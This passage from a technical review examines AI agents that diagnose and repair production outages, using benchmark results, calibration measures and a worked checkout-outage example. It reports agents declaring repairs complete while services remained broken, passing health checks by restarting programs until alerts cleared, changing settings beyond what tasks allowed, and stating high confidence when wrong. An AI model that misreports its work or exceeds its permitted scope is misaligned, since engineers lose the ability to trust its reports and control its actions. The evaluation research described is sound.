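| Infrastructure change, such as added capacity or failover | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

In both studies, service came back without a code or configuration fix in about 79% of incidents. Code bugs caused 27% of the Teams incidents, but engineers ended only 7.9% of all Teams incidents by changing code. The pattern extends beyond these two services. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that engineers resolved 56% of incidents caused by software bugs without patching the code.

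Engineers may have diagnosed some of the 79% of incidents that were mitigated without a code fix. An engineer may know exactly which line of code is wrong and still choose a rollback because it is faster. The figure also includes incidents that ended by themselves and those that an outside party fixed, perhaps after a full investigation. Rollbacks and infrastructure changes are the clearest examples of generic mitigations, and they account for 43.5% of the Teams incidents and 27.3% of those in the AI services. The categories also do not show how many mitigations engineers tried without success.

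The breakdown above shows that the 79% is a share of all 152 incidents, but *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues on Microsoft's website, applies it only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs.

The sample is also limited to one service at a company with mature tools for releasing and reverting software, and it excludes about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem.

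The Teams study also suggests that diagnosis is not always what delays mitigation. A complex root cause delayed mitigation in 7.2% of incidents. In about 30%, poor documentation, manual work or slow deployment delayed it even after engineers had identified the cause. The reason for the delay was unclear in another 27.6%, so the share due to diagnosis could be considerably higher than 7.2%.

### Google's test of AI-generated hypotheses

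If diagnosis is only part of the delay, help with diagnosis should shorten outages only somewhat. Google tested an AI system that searches monitoring data, logs, instructions for the service and similar past incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one credible hypothesis and steps for verifying it. Consistent with this expectation, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that mean time to mitigate was 10% lower in the A/B test for incidents with a hypothesis than for those without one. The same reduction would save the shop two minutes of its 20-minute wait, or $2,000.

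Google measured this itself and does not report the number of incidents, a margin of error, or how often the hypotheses were right. The gain may be small because many of the hypotheses were wrong, or because engineers spend much of an outage on other work.

Google reports a larger reduction, roughly 44%, from dashboards that gather an incident's evidence in one place. That figure covers only incidents the dashboards support, and the paper does not explain how Google measured it.

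### A rule for the first five minutes

An agent can investigate while it prepares a mitigation, so it doesn't have to follow one doctrine throughout. A reasonable rule for the first five minutes is:

1. **Measure the harm and look for special dangers.** If the system is corrupting data, stop it from writing any more. If it is overloaded, reduce incoming traffic before draining or restarting anything. Call the engineer if the harm is serious.
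2. **Save what the likely mitigation would destroy.** Copy the logs, and list recent changes and the servers they reached.
3. **Choose a mitigation.** Apply one if the evidence supports its least sufficient diagnosis and its undo cost (the time, work and lasting loss involved in reversing it) is low. Verify the target first. If no mitigation qualifies, continue to investigate while the engineer is on the way.

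An agent should restore service first when users are losing something every minute and a reversible mitigation fits what it already knows. It should diagnose first when the harm is small enough that a fix can wait, as it could have with the credential problem at PocketOS. It should also diagnose first when the only available fix could do lasting damage or would destroy evidence that engineers will need and the agent cannot save.

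In the checkout outage, the agent would save the database logs and then revert the configuration. A mistaken failover costs 30 times as much as a mistaken revert, so the agent should not fail over on the same evidence. It should not delete and rebuild the environment at all in those five minutes, because that would destroy the shop's data and the evidence of what went wrong.

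## How often language models find the right cause and the right fix

The agent in the checkout outage gives its diagnosis a 60% chance of being right. Researchers measure how often such diagnoses are right using benchmarks, sets of test failures whose causes they already know. When agents built on 2026 models face one incident at a time, they name the cause in about 40–70% of cases. They repair the system in about 25–80% of cases, depending on the model and on how strictly researchers check the repair. When many faults overlap, they repair almost none.

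### How researchers judge a diagnosis

In some benchmarks, the agent reads recorded metrics, logs and traces from a past failure and names the cause. Every agent gets the same evidence, but none can try anything out, so these benchmarks test only diagnosis. In others, researchers run a live application with simulated customers, break it deliberately (a method called fault injection), and give the agent tools to investigate and repair it.

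Diagnoses are hard to grade because engineers can describe the same cause in many ways. Researchers mark some correct answers wrong if they accept only an exact label, and they reward some wrong answers if they measure how closely the wording resembles the official explanation.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong diagnosis can score highly when answers are graded by their similarity to the official explanation. The researchers collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave language models the title and a summary of each incident and asked for the cause and the mitigation. In one incident from July 2022, customers couldn't attach files to support cases because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model wrongly blamed a backend service,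 an interface or a database, but it scored highly because it repeated the right words about file uploads. Official explanations often take the form "A happened due to B", and A is usually in the summary already, so a model can score well by repeating A and guessing B.

GPT-4.1's first answers about causes averaged about 80 to 82 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts on a scale up to 100. But when the researchers read 375 predicted causes from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, they judged only 26.4% correct, and only seven matched the official cause precisely. Only 25.9% of the predicted mitigations were correct. These models are old and had no telemetry to investigate, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about current agents. The mismatch between similarity and correctness is a problem for any study that relies on similarity scores.

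*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades diagnoses with a checklist instead. A language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis. They cover whether it names the component where the failure began, whether it gives concrete details such as the wrong port number, and whether it describes the extent of the failure correctly. A diagnosis needs a score of seven-ninths to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time.

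### SREGym's results on single incidents

SREGym has 90 problems on live applications. A repair counts if a program confirms that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The researchers ran each problem three times with Stratus, a research agent built for operations, and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself.

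| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful mitigation, without → with noise | Both correct, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

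Noise reduced the diagnosis rate for every agent, by about ten percentage points for the three stronger ones. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure. Some later found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing. Real systems are noisy, so diagnosis rates in production are probably closer to the lower figures.

Success rates also differed widely between kinds of failure. On 34 problems from older benchmarks, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of noise-free runs. On 13 problems of kinds that SREGym introduced, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes, its rate was 28.2%. The corresponding rates were 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex, and 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

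In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. In self-sustaining overloads, the agents usually found the trigger, but none identified both the trigger and the resource limit it interacted with. When two separate faults were active, agents tended to stop at a partial explanation.

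Thirteen problems are too few for precise estimates. Claude Code did better on them with noise (48.7%) than without it, probably by chance. But the drop in the noise-free runs is large for all three stronger agents, so it is unlikely to be chance alone.

The agents could also be slow. Claude Code took almost 12 minutes on average to mitigate a failure, counting runs that hit the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes. In the checkout outage, that would be more than half of the 20 minutes that passed before the engineer's fix.

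### Repairs that look finished

A poor repair can still pass a health check. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by restarting programs until the alert cleared. SREGym's check is stricter, but it does not test whether a repair survives a restart.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, test for this, and they use newer models. Their 20 tasks run on online-shop software, a business management system and a workplace chat application. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made 3,000 attempts in total, with an hour for each. A repair has to pass two gates:

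- **The outcome gate** checks that the service works. Simulated customers keep using the application for three minutes after the agent finishes, and the error rate, response times and share of successful requests must stay within limits set on a healthy system.
- **The safety gate** checks that the repair lasts and did no other harm. The test program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

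For each task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted correct fix passes and that doing nothing fails.

The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time according to the paper's abstract, 65% according to its conclusion and 60% according to a chart of results by task. Averaged over all reasoning-length settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The other seven models passed between 26% and 39%. These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%.

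About 71% of all attempts passed the outcome gate, but only 38% also passed the safety gate. So in nearly half of the attempts where the service was working again, the repair was unsafe, did not last, or went beyond what the task allowed. A company might accept some of these repairs, since an agent can fail the safety gate by changing a harmless setting that was not on its list, but it would be less likely to accept a repair that disappears at the next restart.

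Fu and colleagues sorted roughly 1,900 failures by what went wrong. A failure can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change | 448 |
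| The agent ran out of time or steps before declaring that it had finished | 317 |

Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. When agents made only part of the fix, they passed 2.5% of the time, but they declared the repair complete in 549 of 595 such cases. An agent that has found one real fault may have little reason to suspect a second, particularly if the alert has stopped.

More reasoning barely helped. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost per attempt rose by a factor of 2.3.

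### Many faults at once

An on-call engineer may have several incidents open at once, without being told which alerts belong to which. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) simulates this by injecting about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, with about six active at a time on average. Every two minutes, the agent reads the alerts so far and has just under two minutes to investigate and act.

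For each fault, the researchers record whether the agent grouped its alerts into an incident (*g*), located the responsible service and the faulty item in it (*l*), and repaired it in time (*r*). Each is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is:

score = 100 × the average over all faults of (*g* + *gl* + *glr*) / 3

An agent gets credit for locating a fault only if it grouped the fault's alerts, and credit for a repair only if it located the fault correctly. A forbidden action, such as trying to read protected passwords, halves the score, but no agent attempted one.

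The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group alerts and calls a language model once each time it wakes. A simple program that uses no language model and looks up each alert in a table of standard actions came second, with 33.5. Claude Code and Codex, which had more freedom to investigate, scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

Nearly all of these points came from grouping and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main tests, and agents handled only three correctly from start to finish. Some agents made matters worse for customers. One method, running on Kimi K2.5, left about 50% more requests failing or slow than there would have been with no agent.

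The test is harsh because it has 60 faults in an hour, which no normal service has, and each fault disappears by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, so a correct repair after that gets no credit. The researchers also chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger ones might do much better. One of the agents repaired half of the faults when it faced five and 18% when it faced ten. Those shorter runs also gave it more time for each fault, so the heavier load does not explain all of the difference.

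### The gap between a correct diagnosis and a valid fix

Agents in the benchmarks often diagnose a failure correctly but fail to repair it, whereas in the worked outage a correct diagnosis always leads to a successful fix.

In SREGym, agents that diagnosed the failure correctly went on to repair it 68–89% of the time. This range includes the 80% chance, used in the earlier example calculation, that a fix works when the cause is right. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Fu et al., 2026) finds a wider gap between diagnosis and repair. It uses a benchmark called R2Act to compare diagnoses and recovery plans for the same incidents, and reports that 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. Some methods often identified a plausible component to repair but chose an invalid operation for it.

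The gap is probably wider in R2Act because R2Act scores the plan a model proposes, whereas an agent in SREGym can see that a fix failed and try another. An agent that can safely make only one attempt is closer to the R2Act case.

SRE-Marathon gives an example in which a faulty release had the wrong version label and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the system rejected. It rolled back the release only about two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect. In another run with the same type of fault, the highest-scoring method rolled back the release about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

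In Incident-Arena, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, so they rarely had trouble getting started. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the reference fix, but 41% of these attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, for example while a backlog of work remained or records damaged by the fault were still wrong. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule. For example, some agents fixed a limit on database connections but then raised it too far.

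Agents may fall far short of human experts at repairing databases. DBA-Bench (2026) tests repairs in 106 scenarios on live PostgreSQL databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. The checkout agent's proposed fix would also change a database, so this comparison is more relevant to it than the general averages are. DiagDBench (2026), a newer benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also finds persistent limitations in agents that diagnose and repair databases.

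In SREGym, agents also repaired the system in 22–62% of the runs where they had diagnosed it wrongly. Some agents matched a symptom to a standard remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure had continued, formed a new theory and tried again. For Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 30% of successful repairs in the noise-free tests followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate to a mechanism that undoes failed changes before the agent retries.

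Retrying is cheap only when each failed fix is cheap. Without noise, the same agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In the checkout outage, three mistaken configuration reverts would cost $6,000, while three mistaken failovers would cost $180,000. SREGym would count both sequences as successes if the fourth attempt worked.

### Correct answers without evidence

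An agent can also name the right cause without adequate evidence for it. Cloud-OpsBench (2026) tests diagnosis on 754 recorded cases from Kubernetes systems. Fu and colleagues cite a root-cause accuracy of 0.76 but an "evidence closure" rate of only 0.38, and conclude that the diagnoses are often ungrounded. If both figures are shares of the same set of cases, at least half of the correct diagnoses lacked adequate evidence.

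A benchmark gives a correct guess the same score as a proven diagnosis. During an outage, nobody yet knows whether a diagnosis is correct, so an engineer who has to approve a fix needs to see the evidence. Guessing is also less likely than reasoning from evidence to work on a new system. For example, a model that blames the most recent change will score well on a benchmark where recent changes caused most of the failures, but it will do badly when the cause is a failing disk.

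Most benchmarks guarantee that something is broken, which makes guessing easier and means that an agent never loses points for reporting a fault in a healthy system. Of the 1,079 tasks in ORCA-bench (2026), which uses recorded telemetry, 195 are control cases with no fault. It is the only one of the 13 benchmarks compared by Fu and colleagues that fully tests whether an agent can conclude that nothing needs fixing. They also report that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

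This ability matters in production because many alerts are false or resolve on their own. If an agent treats every alert as a fault, it will eventually try to repair a healthy system. At the shop, a needless configuration revert might cost only $2,000, but a needless failover could cause the outage the agent was trying to prevent.

### Why a pass rate is not the diagnosis probability

Even if the shop's agent diagnosed 70% of the problems in a benchmark correctly, there are several reasons not to set *p* for the checkout outage to 70%.

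The benchmark may contain a different mixture of failures from the system where the agent will work. Fu and colleagues designed their tasks around weaknesses in leading models, which lowers the scores, while many older benchmarks consist of simple faults in a quiet system. Even an average over a representative mixture can be a poor guide to a particular failure. The overall pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on Incident-Arena differ by only five points. But in one task, where sending messages becomes very slow and then storage slows down too, GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13. In another, which involves a misleading storage problem, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 of 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.

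A benchmark may also measure something other than *p*. SREGym's checklist requires details that a fix might not need. An agent that overstates how far a failure has spread could fail the checklist but still know enough to roll back a release. The diagnosis rate would then underestimate *p*. The repair rate can overestimate it because it includes lucky fixes and successes after several wrong attempts, so neither rate gives the chance that the first fix will work.

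Finally, a pass rate ignores the evidence in the present outage. Imagine that the agent has diagnosed 100 earlier outages, all of which followed a configuration change, and that it was right in 70:

| Evidence for blaming the change | Outages | Correct diagnoses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the servers that received the change failed | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| The failure began soon after the change | 40 | 16 | 40% |
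| All outages | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Although the agent's overall accuracy is 70%, the best estimate of *p* from these records is 40% if the agent knows only that the checkout failed soon after someone changed the configuration. The estimate rises to 90% if the agent then finds that an otherwise identical database without the change is working normally.

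## Getting a confidence figure that matches how often the agent is right

During a live outage, the agent needs a probability that its current diagnosis is right, which a benchmark average can't provide. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model, which will nearly always give a number. Before a company uses that number to decide whether to apply a fix, it should check the number for calibration (whether it matches how often the agent is right) and discrimination (whether it tends to be higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones).

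### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the observed frequency, so that about 80% of the diagnoses given 80% prove right. For every level of confidence *x*:

P(diagnosis is correct | stated confidence = *x*) = *x*

Confidence figures discriminate if they tend to be higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

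*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. In the 100 imagined outages, 70 diagnoses were right: 54 of the 60 with strong evidence and 16 of the 40 with weak evidence. Three agents make these same diagnoses but give different confidence figures.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
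|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | 90% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| C | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Agent A is calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help in choosing which diagnoses to trust. Agent B's figure separates right diagnoses from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but more than half of the diagnoses it gives 90% confidence are wrong. Agent C is calibrated, and its figure separates right from wrong diagnoses as well as B's does.

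B is easier to fix than A. A team with this table can read B's 99% as 90% and its 90% as 40%, which makes B equivalent to C. No conversion works for A, because A gives good and bad diagnoses the same figure.

Researchers often report only the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct. It is 0 for A and 0.25 for B, so a team using only this measure would choose A. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent scores well only if its confidence figures are both calibrated and well ranked. A scores 0.21, B 0.25 and C 0.15.

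Real methods can behave like agent A. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested one that appeared well calibrated but whose scores barely separated an agent's successes from its failures.

### Asking the model

The closest test to outage diagnosis is *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026), a Cisco study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed failed Wi-Fi connections from recordings of their network traffic. The model stated a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, however hard the case was. The AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers scored each diagnosis by whether it cited the right packets and left checking the stated causes to future work, so the result is only indirect evidence about root-cause diagnosis.

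In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
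| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence. Claude's estimate fell during the work in 97% of tasks, but it fell by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a drop in confidence may be a poor signal for when to call an engineer.

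More recent models are still often confident when wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on question answering. The models stated confidence of about 80% or more for 120 of 167 wrong answers. OpenAI's model was right about 82% of the time when it stated about 98% confidence, while the confidence Anthropic's model stated nearly matched its accuracy unless the relevant evidence was buried.

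*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are overconfident because they have already chosen an action and so have a reason to justify it. The paper finds stated confidence useful for ranking cases by how likely the agent is to be right, but not as a probability. Even the ranking was poor in the Wi-Fi and programming tests, so a company has to measure how well it works for its own agent.

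If the agent's confidence figures rank cases well, past outcomes can be used to correct them. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequency of success. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the curve only rises, it can't change the order of the estimates, and the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected estimates matched the model's average success rate but barely distinguished the tasks it completed from those it failed.

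Training can improve the ranking too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state its confidence at every step and rewards it for how closely those figures match the eventual outcome. In several simulated environments, the figures gave a reliable early signal of success or failure. This training would require many tasks with known outcomes, and a company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to do it.

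### Repeated runs and second opinions

If a diagnosis follows from the evidence, the agent should reach it again when it investigates from scratch. But runs of the same model share its blind spots, so they can all make the same mistake.

Henry and colleagues ran Claude three times on each recording of a confirmed failure, with three candidate diagnoses per run, and took the majority verdict. A single run missed 21% of the failures and the majority verdict missed 50%, because many candidates were cautious verdicts such as "no issue found". In three cases all nine candidates were wrong, and so was a second model, Llama 3.3 70B. Runs of an operations agent might similarly agree on a wrong diagnosis if each attributes the failure to the latest change.

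Agreement between models from different companies can be just as uninformative. Before the programming tasks began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Conflicting diagnoses are more informative, since at most one can be right if the outage has a single cause.

A second model is more useful when its job is to find faults. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. One reviewer had given a one-line change an 85% chance of success because it resembled existing code. The fault-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the change, which did fail, a 25% chance.

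This approach reduced Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. With GPT, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so they didn't separate the two any better. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the gains in AUROC, and each review cost about twice as much.

The biggest improvement in the Wi-Fi study came from a judge that compared all the candidate diagnoses with the recorded packets, which reduced the error rate from 25% to 4%. The test favored the judge, because the judge also saw a human expert's notes and a similar process had produced the reference answers. The judge also improved the diagnoses themselves, so only four errors remained for testing any confidence score.

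A judge can rate the steps of an investigation as well as its conclusion. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that most methods look only at the agent's last action, though it depends on everything before it. King and colleagues break an agent's work into separate claims, estimate confidence in each from the evidence, and combine the estimates. In tests with three benchmarks and three models, their method gave better-calibrated figures than asking the model for its confidence or sampling repeated answers.

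In the checkout outage, the claims might be that the configuration change reached the primary database node, that this node failed first, and that the new setting can cause such a failure. An engineer could see which claim was weakest and check it.

### Comparing with past incidents

A company's old incidents contain knowledge that a general model lacks. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used them to estimate confidence in root causes that language models had proposed for cloud incidents. For each new incident, the system retrieved an average of about 15 similar ones from a store of 98,308. GPT-4 then judged whether those incidents held enough evidence to reason about the new one, and separately scored the proposed cause against them. A final step used another 2,000 incidents to convert the two scores into one confidence level.

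GPT-4's own diagnoses were right 43.4% of the time. The combined figure had a calibration error of 0.082, compared with 0.261 for the score of the proposed cause alone. Converting that score in the same way reduced its error only to 0.157, so asking whether the evidence was sufficient accounted for much of the gain. When past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate correct ones.

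The weakness is how Zhang and colleagues decided which diagnoses were right. They mostly had GPT-4 rate how similar each diagnosis was to the official cause, and similarity can mislead, as it did in CloudIR-Bench. People checked only the diagnoses with 80–100% confidence and judged 86% of them clearly similar to the official cause.

A company can also use confidence to decide when the system should withhold an answer. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that used simple rules to narrow thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred, then had a Llama model choose the five most likely causes. The true cause was among those five 42% of the time, so the first choice was probably right less often. Meta withheld low-confidence answers, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", but did not publish how many it withheld or how accurate the rest were.

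Withholding low-confidence diagnoses helps only if the agent's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. If agent C withholds diagnoses below 50% confidence, engineers get 60 diagnoses, of which 90% are right. The same rule changes nothing for agent A. The benefit also depends on the kind of question. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small open model checked its own answers and withheld the fifth with the lowest confidence. Its error rate on science questions was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when answers were ranked by the average probability of their words. The difference was smaller on questions about common misconceptions, where the error rates were 39.5% and 44.4%.

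### A rule computed from the investigation

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) replaces the model's estimate of its own confidence with a label calculated without it. ARGUS is an agent that investigates failures in Kubernetes systems and posts a diagnosis in the engineers' chat channel, but cannot change anything. An early version reported its own confidence, but the figure was uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. The label instead depends on the share of the agent's requests for live data that succeeded and on how many of three further sources contributed: written procedures, similar past incidents and background files.

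| Requests that succeeded | No further source | One further source | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no requests made | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

The same investigation record always gives the same label, and an engineer can see where it came from. But Senja and colleagues did not test the labels against outcomes, and they leave calibration to future work. Their published results allow a rough check. Under the rule, seven of their ten test cases would get Very High, three would get High, and none would get a lower label. The diagnosis was fully correct in all three High cases but only partly correct in two of the seven Very High cases. Ten cases, each run once, are too few to show that the rule ranks diagnoses backwards, but they give no sign that it ranks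 them correctly.

The rule measures how well the search for evidence went, not whether the diagnosis is right. In one test, ARGUS had already found why a disk was filling up when an incidental request failed, and that failure alone lowered the label. It is more dangerous when the label should drop but doesn't. In a real incident at the company where the researchers tested ARGUS, the agent correctly reported that the system could not fetch a program image. This happened because a cleanup policy had deleted the image from AWS, where ARGUS had no access. If the agent has no tool to make a request, that request can't fail, so the missing access doesn't lower the label.

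Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the confidence label useful and three ignored it or considered it harmful. One feared that showing a high label too early would send the team in the wrong direction. Several wanted a label that could fall when evidence was missing but never rise above what the evidence supported.

Such labels are simple to test once outcomes are known. In a medical study, *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) grouped a model's diagnoses into low, medium and high confidence and calculated the accuracy of each group. After special training, 82.2% of the model's high-confidence diagnoses were right. Of all its diagnoses, 3.1% were wrong but marked high confidence, compared with 17.4% for a model with simpler training.

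Henry and colleagues tested a score that used fixed rules to combine the validity of the cited evidence with agreement between runs and between models. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the majority verdicts, no better than the model's own confidence figure. Replacing the model's figure with a formula makes confidence consistent, but someone still has to show that the score predicts correct diagnoses.

### How long a track record has to be

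Suppose the shop's agent has given 20 diagnoses a confidence of 90%, and 18 were right. That matches exactly, but 20 cases leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *a* is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the agent was correct in 18 of 20 cases, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so the agent might be wrong anywhere from 3% to 30% of the time. That may be precise enough for a $2,000 configuration revert, but not for a $2 million rebuild.

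Each level of confidence needs its own record of how often the agent is right. Based on Agent C's 100 outages, the interval for its accuracy is 80–95% on diagnoses it rates at 90% and 26–55% on those it rates at 40%.

Very low error rates take much longer to establish. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99^*n* chance of getting *n* cases in a row right. This chance falls below 5% at 299 cases, so a team needs about 300 correct diagnoses in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If one diagnosis is wrong, the team needs about 470 cases in total.

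A company with four serious outages a month would take more than six years to collect 300. Testing on past investigations is quicker, and Meta tested its system this way, using only the information available when each investigation began. A team can also inject faults, though these may be easier to diagnose than real ones.

Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform that runs 50,000 automated analyses a day for more than 300 teams, but an analysis adds to a track record only if someone checks whether it was right. They should compare it with the cause that engineers later confirmed, rather than rely on whether the service recovered.

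### When the next incident is unlike the last

A long record helps only if future incidents resemble past ones. Even a change in the proportions of different kinds of incident can make a confidence figure wrong. If weak-evidence outages grow from 40% of the total to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, and agent A, which always reports 70% confidence, becomes overconfident. Agent C stays calibrated because it bases its figures on the evidence in each case.

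Agent C's confidence figure becomes unreliable when the same evidence no longer predicts the cause as well as it used to. The agent gives 90% confidence that a change is to blame when only the servers that received it have failed. Suppose the company starts sending every change to its oldest servers first, and their disks begin to wear out. The same pattern can now appear whether or not the change is to blame, and the agent couldn't tell the two cases apart from its record.

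*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five statistical models that predict kidney disease. The method gives a set of possible answers intended to include the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Four of the five models reached that rate on patients from the original data, but all five fell below 25% on patients from another source. The guarantee had assumed that new patients would be like the old ones. Using the method for outages requires the same assumption, though the size of the drop may not carry over.

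Both the incidents and the agent can change. A new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool may alter how often the agent is right and how confident it sounds. After such a change, the team should retest the agent on stored incidents before relying on the old conversion from stated confidence to actual accuracy.

Spotting an unfamiliar incident is difficult because different failures can produce similar alerts. Senja and colleagues found that Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary that unrelated incidents look alike in a text search. Three of their tests used the same alert for different faults: a missing program image, a health check that always failed and an invalid command. A search by alert name would have treated all three as familiar.

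The agent can better judge whether an incident is familiar by looking for past incidents that match it on the evidence that told their causes apart. For the checkout outage, these are earlier cases in which someone changed a database setting, the primary node failed, and engineers later confirmed the cause. If the change caused the failure in 24 of 40 such cases, the agent has good grounds for its 60% figure. If there are no such cases, it should report its leading explanation and the evidence for it, and mark the probability as unknown.

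## Sorting fixes by how fully and how fast they can be undone

How sure the agent must be before it applies a fix depends partly on how much of the earlier state an undo would restore, how long that would take, and what would stay lost.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

- A **reversible** action has a further step that restores the earlier state. An agent that adds two servers can remove them again.
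- A **compensable** action has a further step that offsets the effect without erasing it. If a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund one payment, but the customer was short of money for a few days.
- An **irreversible** action has no such step. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, and so is sending customers' passwords to a stranger.

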